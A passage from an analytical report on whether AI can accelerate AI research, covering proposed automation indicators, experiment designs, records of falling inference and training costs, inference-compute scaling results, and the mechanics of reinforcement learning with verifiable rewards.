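| Number and seniority of researchers | A fall suggests that AI is replacing people | Funding, the job market or a change of strategy |
| Division of compute between uses | Growth in internal inference suggests more AI research labour | Market demand, or cheaper ways of doing the same work |
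| Compute as a share of research spending | A rise suggests that AI is replacing paid staff | Bigger training runs, higher chip prices or waste |

Some measures are more informative when compared with each other. For example, internal inference grows in any expanding company, so Chan and colleagues suggest comparing it with inference for customers to separate automation from ordinary growth.

Most of the measures track how much of the research AI does. Amdahl's law implies that this share can rise a long way before progress speeds up. Automating the last human task, such as setting the research direction, could then accelerate progress dramatically while barely changing the measures. Headcount is especially hard to interpret, because people may become more valuable as AI takes over the work around them, and a company might keep hiring more of them until full automation.

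Most of the data would also have to come from the companies, which might understate automation to avoid government intervention. Compute figures are among the most commercially sensitive, and many leading developers stopped disclosing pretraining compute in 2024. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish only industry totals.

### The ideal experiment

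None of these figures directly measures the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress, which Cunningham and Whitfill consider the most uncertain link. The most direct way to measure this effect would be to run the same research programme several times, changing only the model that assists the research.

Suppose a developer has three successive models, A, B and C. It sets a goal, such as cutting the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance, and forms a few dozen teams of similar skill. Every team gets the same starting code, six months, and equal budgets of experiment and inference compute. The developer randomly assigns each team to use A, B, C or no AI. At the end, it trains a new model with each team's methods, using the same amount of compute for each, and compares the results.

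If the teams using A, B and C cut the compute requirement by 20%, 30% and 45% respectively, then switching from A to B made the resulting methods about 14% more efficient, and switching from B to C made them another 27% more efficient. The gains would have reached the next models, the later switch would have contributed more, and growth in compute and staff could not explain the difference. The teams without AI would show how much progress people make by themselves.

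The developer would still learn little from one round about whether the remaining ideas were getting harder to find. To find out, the developer would have to run a second round, starting from the improved methods and using the newly trained models as assistants. Self-sustaining acceleration would require faster progress in the second round than in the first, on the same budgets.

This comparison would be very expensive to run. Ho and Whitfill note that testing whether a method works at the largest scale takes a training run of that scale, which few organisations can afford even once. The comparison would also need many teams, because research progress is uneven and a single lucky discovery could otherwise decide the result. Those teams would have to keep their ideas from each other for six months, while competitors used the newest models everywhere.

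Developers might also be unwilling to take part. In a February update on its trial of AI coding tools, METR (2026) reported that more developers were declining to participate because they did not want to work without AI. This probably biased the measured benefit downwards. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. Comparing an old model with a new one would avoid asking anyone to give up AI, but developers might still decline if the old model was much worse.

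Smaller experiments are feasible. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of research labour and experiment compute, and using AI agents in place of people to save money. A developer could also have agents work with an old model, which people might object to, and repeat the same project many times. But the results would only cover research that AI can do without people. Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and separately testing whether methods found in small training runs still work in larger ones.

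Another option is to replay real decisions. Anthropic took difficult moments from past research sessions and compared Claude's choice of the next step with the human researcher's. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. Researchers can test successive models on the same decisions with little effort, but the test doesn't measure whether the better choices led to a better model.

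The easiest substitute on Cunningham and colleagues' list is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve almost as much as doubling both, a shortage of chips is unlikely to stop the loop soon. The answers would be guesses, but managers already make such guesses when they draw up budgets.

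## Price and efficiency records: how fast a given capability gets cheaper

The proposed loop starts with cheaper inference. Public records are best for inference because AI companies publish their prices and outsiders can test what the models can do. Records of training cost are less complete but go back further. Both show a fixed level of capability getting cheaper, but the measured annual rate ranges from less than twofold to several hundredfold.

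### Following the price of one score

To measure a fall in price, researchers choose a score on a benchmark, find the cheapest model that reaches it at each date, and fit a trend. Epoch AI did this for six benchmarks, using prices up to early 2025. One of its series starts with the original GPT-4, which scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. These models then reached at least that score at successively lower prices:

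| Date | Model | Price per million tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 | 33% |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 | 50% |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 | 36% |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 | 33% |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 | 39% |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 | 53% |

From the first row to the last, the price fell about 310-fold in 21 months, or roughly 26-fold a year. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted through all six points, falls 40-fold a year. Almost all of the drop came in the first 14 months. After that the price hardly changed, but the same money bought a much better score. The method doesn't capture this improvement because it treats every score above 33% alike.

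Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and score level. Some of these trends cover very short periods. The one for GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, for example, uses four models released within seven months. The fastest falls were the most recent, and Epoch AI was unsure they would last.

A price per token can mislead, because some models use far more tokens than others to answer the same question. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore multiplied each model's token prices by the number of tokens it used on the whole test. They took old prices from archived web pages covering April 2024 to November 2025, and kept the models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. They then estimated how fast the cost fell at a given score:

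| Benchmark | Annual fall in cost | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 |

The software estimate is based on only 13 data points, and its interval includes the possibility that costs rose. That is unfortunate because programming is probably the most relevant of the three to AI research.

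### Why the price estimates are so far apart

Part of the gap between the two studies comes from pricing whole tests instead of tokens. Reasoning models can be cheap per token but expensive to use because they generate so many tokens. But newer models sometimes need fewer tokens for the same result, a saving that the price per token does not capture. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) cites an Epoch AI comparison in which o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score about 27% on a set of university-level mathematics problems in April 2025. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 matched that score with 5 million.

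Gundlach and colleagues' data also started a year later than Epoch AI's, so they may have missed an unusually fast early period. They had almost ten times as many models per benchmark. The choice of models affects the estimate too. When they added models that an earlier one had already beaten on both price and score, the estimated price decline on GPQA Diamond slowed from 5.3-fold to 3.8-fold a year.

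The rate of decline depends even more on the level of performance. The price fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores, but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. The high band is probably the better guide to the feedback loop, since developers learn little from training on problems that cheap models already solve. But it also has the shortest history, so its trend is the easiest to overestimate.

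Token prices fall much more slowly when the benchmark score is not held fixed. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that they halve every 1.10 years among economy models and every 1.55 years among mid-tier ones, or fall about 1.9-fold and 1.6-fold a year. An economy model today can do far more than one from three years ago, so these rates leave out most of the improvement.

### How the best result can get dearer

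While the cost of a fixed score was falling, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues explain this with a simple calculation, which the table below extends over two years. The calculation assumes that the cost of any given score falls tenfold a year and that each ten-point improvement takes 100 times as much inference. The bold figures are for each year's best score.

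| | Cost of scoring 60% | Cost of scoring 70% | Cost of scoring 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | **$100** | $10,000 | $1,000,000 |
| One year later | $10 | **$1,000** | $100,000 |
| Two years later | $1 | $100 | **$10,000** |

In every column, the price of a run falls to a tenth each year, but a run at the record level becomes ten times more expensive. A developer with $100,000 could buy 1,000 runs at the record level in the first year. A year later, the same money would buy 10,000 runs at that level but only 100 at the new record level.

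The effect on the feedback loop therefore depends on which problems the developer wants to train on. Developers can generate plenty of rollouts on last year's hardest problems, but may get fewer on problems at the limit of what models can do. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that this scarcity could slow development, because reinforcement learning needs many attempts at increasingly complex tasks.

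### What made inference cheaper

Some of the fall in price is not due to better AI. To separate the causes, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Companies hosting the same open model compete, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. If prices fall faster when closed models are included, the difference may reflect shrinking profit margins. Gundlach and colleagues also divided out the fall in hardware costs, which they took to be 30% a year.

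Their estimates imply the following split. The factors in each column multiply to give the total.

| Cause | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME | Could AI have produced it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper computation from better chips | 1.4 | 1.4 | Yes, but new chip designs take many months to reach production |
| Thinner margins | 1.2 | 2.5 | No |
| Everything else | 3.2 | 3.3 | Yes, at least some of it |
| Total annual fall | 5.3 | 11.7 | |

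Estimates of "everything else" are similar on the two benchmarks, and Gundlach and colleagues interpret them as algorithmic progress of about threefold a year. But they calculated this factor by dividing out the other two, so any error in those two affects it. For instance, if hosts of open models also cut their margins, some of the threefold gain came from competition. Including open models that were already behind on price and score removes the gain on GPQA Diamond and cuts it to about 1.9-fold on Mock AIME, although those models may have been built for speed or other tasks.

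Smaller models account for some of the remainder. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) lists distillation and "overtraining" among the ways to get more from each parameter, or weight, in a model. Overtraining means training a small model on extra data to reach a level of performance that a larger model could reach with less data and cheaper training. This raises the training cost but makes every later use cheaper. Distillation is the clearest case of AI making AI cheaper, because a stronger model supplies the training material. AI contributes to overtraining only if it wrote or selected some of the data.

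Serving techniques reduce the cost of running a trained model. In speculative sampling, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, which is faster than generating them one at a time. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only part of the network. People devised these methods, but AI systems can now write and tune much of the code that implements them.

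The rest comes from better training methods and data, which let a model of the same size do more. In 2024 the investment firm a16z cited improvements in post-training, as well as open models that had reduced profit margins across the industry. Price data alone can't separate these technical causes.

### Training the same capability with less compute

For training, the equivalent measure is the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, applied this measure to AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019, researchers could match AlexNet's performance with 44 times less compute, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. Hardware improving at the original pace of Moore's law would have delivered an 11-fold gain over the same period.

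Language models have improved faster. In the most recent estimate for a fixed target, Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's pretraining loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better. An earlier estimate for language models was a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, also about 2.5-fold a year.

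GPT-2 is a very low bar by now, and predicting text is only part of what developers want. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure efficiency across a wide range of abilities. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using the equation

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Fitting the equation to all the scores at once puts every model on one scale, even if two models never took the same test. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same approach.

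Ho and colleagues estimated that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. A more direct check gave answers from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of around tenfold, so the sixfold figure is very uncertain. Still, a sixfold annual gain would compound to about 280,000-fold over seven years, far more than the 700-fold in the GPT-2 record.

The broader measure can capture gains from reinforcement learning and from data aimed at particular skills, even when they don't improve the prediction of ordinary text. It can also capture gains from methods that work best in large training runs.

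### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where the 22,000-fold gain came from. They trained small language models with individual improvements removed and measured how much extra compute each model needed to reach the same loss. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 10. They estimated from published work that other improvements contributed another factor of less than 10, so at small scale all these improvements could explain a gain of less than 100-fold.

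Much of the missing gain seems to come from methods that save more compute as training runs grow. The largest was the switch from LSTMs, older networks that read text one step at a time, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. Transformers needed 7.9 times less compute than LSTMs to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one. The trend implies about 77 times less at the scale of 2017's training runs. The other scale-dependent change was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

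These two changes make up 88% of the gain that Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. But the reconstruction accounts for only a 3,360-fold gain, and it extrapolates a long way from models with at most 29 million parameters.

If this is right, some apparent algorithmic progress came from growing compute, which made old discoveries more valuable. That part would stop if the stock of chips were fixed, so estimates of the returns to research (r) that include it are too high.

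In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts the argument but thinks the error is small. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the 2026 model, so the new methods look about 3.3 times as efficient. To estimate progress on fixed hardware, the company should instead test the 2026 methods with 10^25 operations. The 2025 methods might need 2.5 × 10^25 to match that result, which would put the gain at 2.5 times. Davidson guesses that companies actually measure progress every few months, which would make the error smaller because compute grows less between measurements.

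Even a small error could matter. Correcting the estimate from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold would lower the logarithmic growth rate by about a quarter and take Tadepalli's central efficiency return from 1.07 to about 0.8, well below the threshold for acceleration.

### Anthropic's figures for 2026

Newer evidence suggests that recent progress has depended less on ever larger training runs than outsiders believed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Public estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outside assessment, guesses that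 algorithms account for around 60% to 80% of AI progress.

The total includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform*. Another participant, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. An outsider also can't calculate a growth rate from an upper limit for most models, because that would require the training compute and capabilities of successive models.

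The disclosure also does not show that algorithms can keep improving without more chips. It covers the compute used to train the models, but not the compute used in the experiments that led to their training methods. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company could keep its training runs the same size for years while using many more chips to look for better training methods.

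### Whether AI caused the fall

Costs were falling long before AI could help reduce them. Human researchers produced the 44-fold efficiency gain in image recognition between 2012 and 2019 and nearly all of the 22,000-fold gain in language models. We would therefore expect costs to keep falling even if AI contributed nothing.

AI's contribution to algorithmic progress might make prices fall faster, but the price records are too imprecise to detect a modest effect. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI currently speeds up overall AI progress by a factor of about 1.15 to 1.2. If algorithms would have made inference three times cheaper each year without AI's help, a 1.2-times speed-up would make it about 3.7 times cheaper. Both rates are well within the 90% interval for the algorithmic part of the price fall on GPQA Diamond, which runs from 1.5 to 6.8. That price series also ends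 in November 2025, so it includes no 2026 models.

A much larger acceleration would be easier to detect, but its cause might still be unclear because AI companies have also been adding staff and chips. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, expects progress to speed up further as AI takes on more research into algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. To test that expectation, Anthropic would have to record which improvements its models found and how much compute each one saved.

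## Experiments on inference compute: what longer and repeated attempts buy

Falling prices let a developer run a model for longer, or more often, on the same problem. This helps the feedback loop only if the extra computation produces correct answers the model would otherwise have missed. In experiments from 2025 and 2026 it often did so, but the gains ranged from almost nothing to more than 20 percentage points, depending on the task and on how the researchers used the tokens.

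### Ways to spend more on one problem

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to let the model write a longer chain of thought. An agent, a model that works in many steps with tools such as a command line, can also use the extra compute to test its work, notice mistakes and try something else. Researchers call this serial scaling because each step builds on the ones before. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes parallel scaling, in which the model produces several candidate solutions and a selection rule chooses among them. The rule can be a vote for the most common answer or a score from a verifier.

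A verifier can also guide the search as it runs. In *What If We Allocate Test-Time Compute Adaptively?*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) had a second model score each reasoning step, then used the scores to drop weak lines of reasoning early and extend promising ones. This worked better than allocating compute the same way on every problem, with several-fold improvements on harder mathematics tests.

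In a team of agents, one agent usually divides the problem and others work on the parts. Unlike agents making independent attempts, team members can build on each other's discoveries, but they use tokens to coordinate and can pass on each other's mistakes. The experiments below mostly used single agents, so they provide little evidence about teams.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success, which researchers call pass@k, is therefore

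1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40% with 10 attempts and 99% with 100. Another 900 attempts would add less than one percentage point.

The formula holds for a single problem. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) points out that applying it to a benchmark's average success rate gives too high an answer. Suppose a model solves half the problems 10% of the time and never solves the other half. Its average is 5%, but after ten attempts at each problem it will have solved about 33% of them, not the 40% the formula gives. After 100 attempts it will have solved 50%, and more attempts won't raise that figure.

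Repeated attempts are not fully independent because they come from the same model and share its weaknesses. If the model misreads a question once, it will probably misread it again. After 50 failures on a question, a developer should suspect that p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is much lower than the average across questions suggested, and that another 50 attempts are not worth running.

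### Finding the correct answer

If each attempt is correct with probability p = 0.05, a batch of 100 attempts almost certainly contains a correct answer, along with about 95 wrong ones. Picking one at random gives a correct answer only 5% of the time. Voting works if the wrong answers are scattered enough that the correct one is the most common, but it fails if the model gives a particular wrong answer more often than the correct one.

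*InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can organise scattered information, ran GPT-5.6 Terra three times on each task. Merging the runs by consensus changed the average score by −0.2 points, and a majority vote changed it by +0.5. Both used three times as many tokens as a single run. Choosing the best of the three runs with the answer key added 4.5 points, so the runs included better answers that neither method reliably picked out. At a higher reasoning effort, the model used 12% more tokens and scored one point lower, which is within the margin of error.

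Using a model as the verifier only partly solves this. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* examined 36 command-line tasks on which some runs had succeeded and others had failed. The model-based verifier's scores were close together, with a median gap of 0.049 and a gap below 0.02 on 14 tasks, so a small scoring error could lead the system to choose a failed run. Mathematics and programming are easier to verify because a program can often check the result directly. Even there, extra compute makes little difference on tasks the model already solves or almost never solves, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026).

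### What larger budgets bought

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested several of these methods side by side. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. They allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per run and up to 999 submissions, and replaced the older parts of long sessions with summaries so that the model could keep working. Each model had ten runs at every task, five with feedback on whether each submission was correct and five without.

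The table gives the average gains in percentage points. The last column compares one long run with ten shorter runs that together use the same number of tokens.

| Benchmark | Raising the usual token budget | More submissions, no feedback | More submissions, with feedback | Ten short runs instead of one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | +11.7 (1 million to 10 million) | +5.3 | +7.5 | +2.8 |
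| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | +11.9 (64,000 to 5 million) | +9.3 | +25.2 | +18.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | +1.3 (7.3 million to 10 million) | +8.4 | +12.4 | +6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | +0.3 (16 million to 30 million) | +12.7 | +16.0 | +2.8 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | +0.3 (16,000 to 10 million) | +12.7 | +15.7 | +28.3 |

The gains from larger budgets on the two programming benchmarks are small partly because the starting budgets were already generous. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on those benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. The FrontierMath figures are uncertain because the sample had only 12 problems.

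The researchers gave credit if any submission was correct, so all of these gains depend on someone being able to recognise a correct answer. When they counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. Gains like those in the table are therefore realistic for a developer with a verifier, but not for an ordinary user asking for medical advice.

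Without feedback, more than 90% of runs on every benchmark except TerminalBench ended before the model ran out of tokens, because it kept submitting essentially the same answer. On FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, the first three or four submissions produced 90% of the total gain from resubmitting.

Newer models made better use of large budgets. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two runs solved it. By that measure, newer models reached more tasks on every benchmark in this part of the analysis, which also included a set of hacking tasks. They also solved those tasks more reliably on all benchmarks but HealthBench. Savings in tokens per solution were less consistent. In the formula's terms, progress mostly raised p, sometimes from near zero, and did less to reduce the tokens used per attempt.

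But the newer models gained less from parallel attempts. On FrontierMath, the three most recent models solved fewer problems with ten short runs than with one long run. So the same money buys fewer rollouts on hard problems that need long runs.

Cybersecurity tasks have shown the steadiest gains, probably because an agent can test whether an attack works. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. On a separate set of shorter hacking tasks, AISI estimated that the best models' time horizon at an 80% success rate (the usual rate is 50%) was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The trend in time horizons over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so the measured speed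 of AI progress depends partly on the tester's token budget.

### Trading training compute for inference compute

In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Ord compared training to an employee's education and inference to the time the employee gets for a task. Up to a point, more time can make up for less education. In an example from MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a model trained with about 10^25 operations needed 111,300 tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, while one trained with a tenth as much compute needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many.

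Whether this saves money depends on how much the developer will use the model. Suppose the smaller training run costs $10 million and the larger one $100 million, and that tokens cost the same from either model. The smaller run saves $90 million but multiplies the inference bill by 14, so it is cheaper overall only if the larger model's inference bill would have been less than about $7 million. A larger model's tokens usually cost more, which would raise this figure. A laboratory that wants answers to a few very hard questions may prefer to spend more on inference, but a company with millions of customers will usually prefer to spend more on training.

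Repeated attempts also affect what kind of model to train. In 2024, Brown and colleagues and Snell and colleagues showed that a small model with many attempts could match or beat a larger model, but they took the models as given. Roberts and colleagues optimised training and repeated attempts together. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and drawing k samples takes about 2Nk operations for each token generated. One sample from a 70-billion-parameter model therefore takes as much inference compute as 100 samples from a 700-million-parameter one. Roberts and colleagues fitted their equations to more than 100 small models and found that the best choice was a much smaller model trained on far more data than the standard 20 tokens per parameter. They then trained such models, which did better, as predicted. But all of the models had fewer than a billion parameters,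 the tasks were simple, and pass@k again assumes that someone can identify the correct sample.

Training and inference compute can be traded for each other only over a limited range. In 2023, Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* measured how far several techniques could each go before saving one unit of one kind of compute required more than six of the other. Varying the balance between model size and training data could shift training compute about 16-fold and inference compute about fivefold. According to Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many*, the usable range is often a few powers of ten. Beyond it, the success rate may be so close to zero that no practical number of attempts will help. On FrontierMath, for example, the two oldest models in McFadyen and colleagues' experiment levelled off early, while later ones mostly kept improving as the budget grew.

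Rates for reinforcement learning are much less certain. In Ord's *How well does RL scale* (2025), they come mainly from two charts that OpenAI published with o1 in 2024. On one, 100 times more inference raised the score on a mathematics exam from roughly 20% to 80%. On the other, 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord inferred that matching a 100-fold increase in inference would take a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, that the charts had few data points, and that training methods had probably improved a lot since.

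Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* tries to separate the effect of training from that of longer reasoning by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early reasoning model, with the older Claude that it was probably built from. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 34 points higher on a set of hard mathematics problems. About 6 of those points remained when Ord compared the two models at equal length, and the other 28 came from reasoning up to 30 times as long. Longer reasoning accounted for 63% of the gain on GPQA Diamond and 92% on a mock AIME. But training taught the model to use long reasoning productively, so crediting those shares to inference alone would understate the effect of training. The comparison also covers only the first step from ordinary models to reasoning models, and later steps may differ.

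### The dispute over cost

If recent progress depended on spending ever more on each task, AI might become too expensive to use just as it became capable enough to do research. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord looked for evidence of this in a 2025 METR chart that shows how each model's time horizon grows with the budget per task. He divided the spending by the horizon to get an hourly cost, which he could compare with $120 an hour for a human software engineer.

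The models cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour at their most economical points, but much more when pushed to their limits. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for tasks of 45 minutes and $120 an hour for tasks of two hours, so the budget per task rose from about $10 to $240 while the tasks became less than three times as long. o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half, where it failed half the time. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, which Ord called moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. He warned that the prices for OpenAI's models seemed to be estimates based on o1, which might make them several times too high, and that he had not plotted hourly cost against release date.

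Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disagrees, arguing in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that bills can rise simply because models are doing larger tasks. Suppose one model does a one-hour task for $4 and its successor does a ten-hour task for $40. The bill is ten times higher, but both models cost about 3% of what a person would. Spending becomes unsustainable only if that percentage keeps rising. The post used invented data, so by itself it doesn't show whether bills are rising because tasks are larger or because models are becoming more expensive relative to people.

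A later analysis on Redwood Research's blog used METR's records of individual runs to compare the cost of successful AI runs with the human cost of the same tasks, for tasks close to each model's time horizon. The AI runs typically cost about 3% as much, with no upward trend across successive models. Capping spending at a quarter, an eighth or even a thirty-second of the human cost barely changed the rate of progress. The time horizon doubled about every three months with or without a cap.

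The two sets of figures differ so much because Ord's cost is a spending limit and Redwood's is what the successful runs used. Suppose a model typically spends $2 on tasks of an hour and a half and $20 on four-hour ones. It needs some successes on the four-hour tasks to reach a measured horizon of an hour and a half, so the limit has to be $20. Dividing $20 by 1.5 gives about $13 an hour, although a typical hour-and-a-half task costs only $1.33 an hour. In METR's data, GPT-5's successes on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, while Ord's method implied a budget of more than $10.

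Redwood's figures are the better evidence on whether AI labour is affordable, but they leave out the cost of failed attempts. Half of attempts fail at a model's time horizon, so if a failure costs as much as a success, the cost rises from 3% to about 6% of a human wage. Failed runs were expensive for some early reasoning models, such as o1 and o3. Redwood also had to estimate prices from total token counts, and METR's tasks are easier to check than much of AI research. But these problems would have to multiply the cost more than tenfold to bring it close to a human wage.

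Ord's data are more informative about the cost of getting more out of an existing model. Both sides expect the returns to shrink at some point, and AISI's hacking results suggest the same. Raising the token limit 20-fold increased the task length only sevenfold, though this too compares spending limits. A developer faces these higher costs if it wants rollouts on problems its model can barely solve, but pays something closer to Redwood's 3% for routine coding help.

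Epoch AI takes a third position, that high costs at the frontier may be real but won't last because the price of a given capability keeps falling. If the price falls tenfold a year, the fast end of Epoch AI's rough estimate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI adds that the fall may slow, because very small models may never make good agents and distilled models seem more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest.

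### Paying once or paying every time

Extra inference doesn't change the model's weights, so the next equally hard problem takes just as much compute. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* notes that a developer can also run fewer copies of each model at once if better performance requires more inference. A laboratory with enough chips for 3,000 AI researchers at ordinary settings could run only 100 if each had to reason 30 times as long. Those copies count as research labour in the growth models, so longer reasoning speeds up research only if better work makes up for having fewer researchers.

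The developer can instead train on the expensive answers. If that raises the success rate from one in 200 to one in 20, at $1 an attempt, the average cost of a correct solution falls from $200 to $20. A training run costing $1.8 million, including the attempts that supplied the data, would pay for itself after 10,000 problems, provided the improvement carries over to problems the model has not seen.

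## Experiments on reinforcement learning with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the main way to turn answers that took a lot of compute to generate into a lasting improvement in a model. Experiments since 2025 leave little doubt that it works on mathematics and programming problems. It is less clear how much it can improve a model, and whether it adds new abilities or makes the model better at using the ones it has.

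### One training step

A common RLVR algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek used in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). One step goes as follows:

1. The model writes a group of rollouts for the same problem.
2. The verifier gives each rollout a reward, usually 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. The result is the rollout's advantage.
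4. Training adjusts the weights so that the tokens in rollouts with positive advantages become more likely, and those in rollouts with negative advantages less likely.

If 2 of 8 rollouts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has about −0.58. Every token in a correct rollout gets the same +1.73, even those in mistaken steps, so GRPO can only separate useful steps from useless ones by averaging over many rollouts. It also limits how much a single update can change the model.

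If all 8 rollouts fail or all 8 succeed, each reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this is worst for problems just beyond what the model can do, where a new way of reasoning would help most.

### What cheaper rollouts add

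If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts on average, the formula for repeated attempts gives about an 8% chance of at least one success in a group of 8 attempts and about a 92% chance in a group of 256. If it solves the problem once in 1,000 attempts, the chances are 0.8% and 23%. The larger group costs 32 times as much, so if the price of an attempt fell tenfold a year, a developer could afford it on the old budget after about 18 months.

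The developer could also spend the saving on more training steps. Thirty-two groups of 8 contain as many successes on average as one group of 256, so it isn't obvious that larger groups are better. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used about 120,000 GPU-hours to compare larger groups with more steps on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The best group size, meaning the number of rollouts per problem, rose with the budget. On easy problems, which the model already solved 30% to 60% of the time, larger groups made the model more consistent. On hard problems, which it solved at most once in 16 tries on average, larger groups helped it find rare successes. But groups of up to 2,048 did no better than groups of 512, and on hard problems the best size levelled off sooner.

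Larger groups can also restart training that has stalled. ProRL, an NVIDIA project, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for much longer than usual, and progress levelled off after about 3,000 steps. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, continued from that point with either 16 or 512 rollouts per problem, on the same 64 chips:

| Rollouts per problem | Extra training (hours) | Maths score | Code score | Logic puzzle score |
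|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 | 134 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 | 123 | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
| 512 | 174 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

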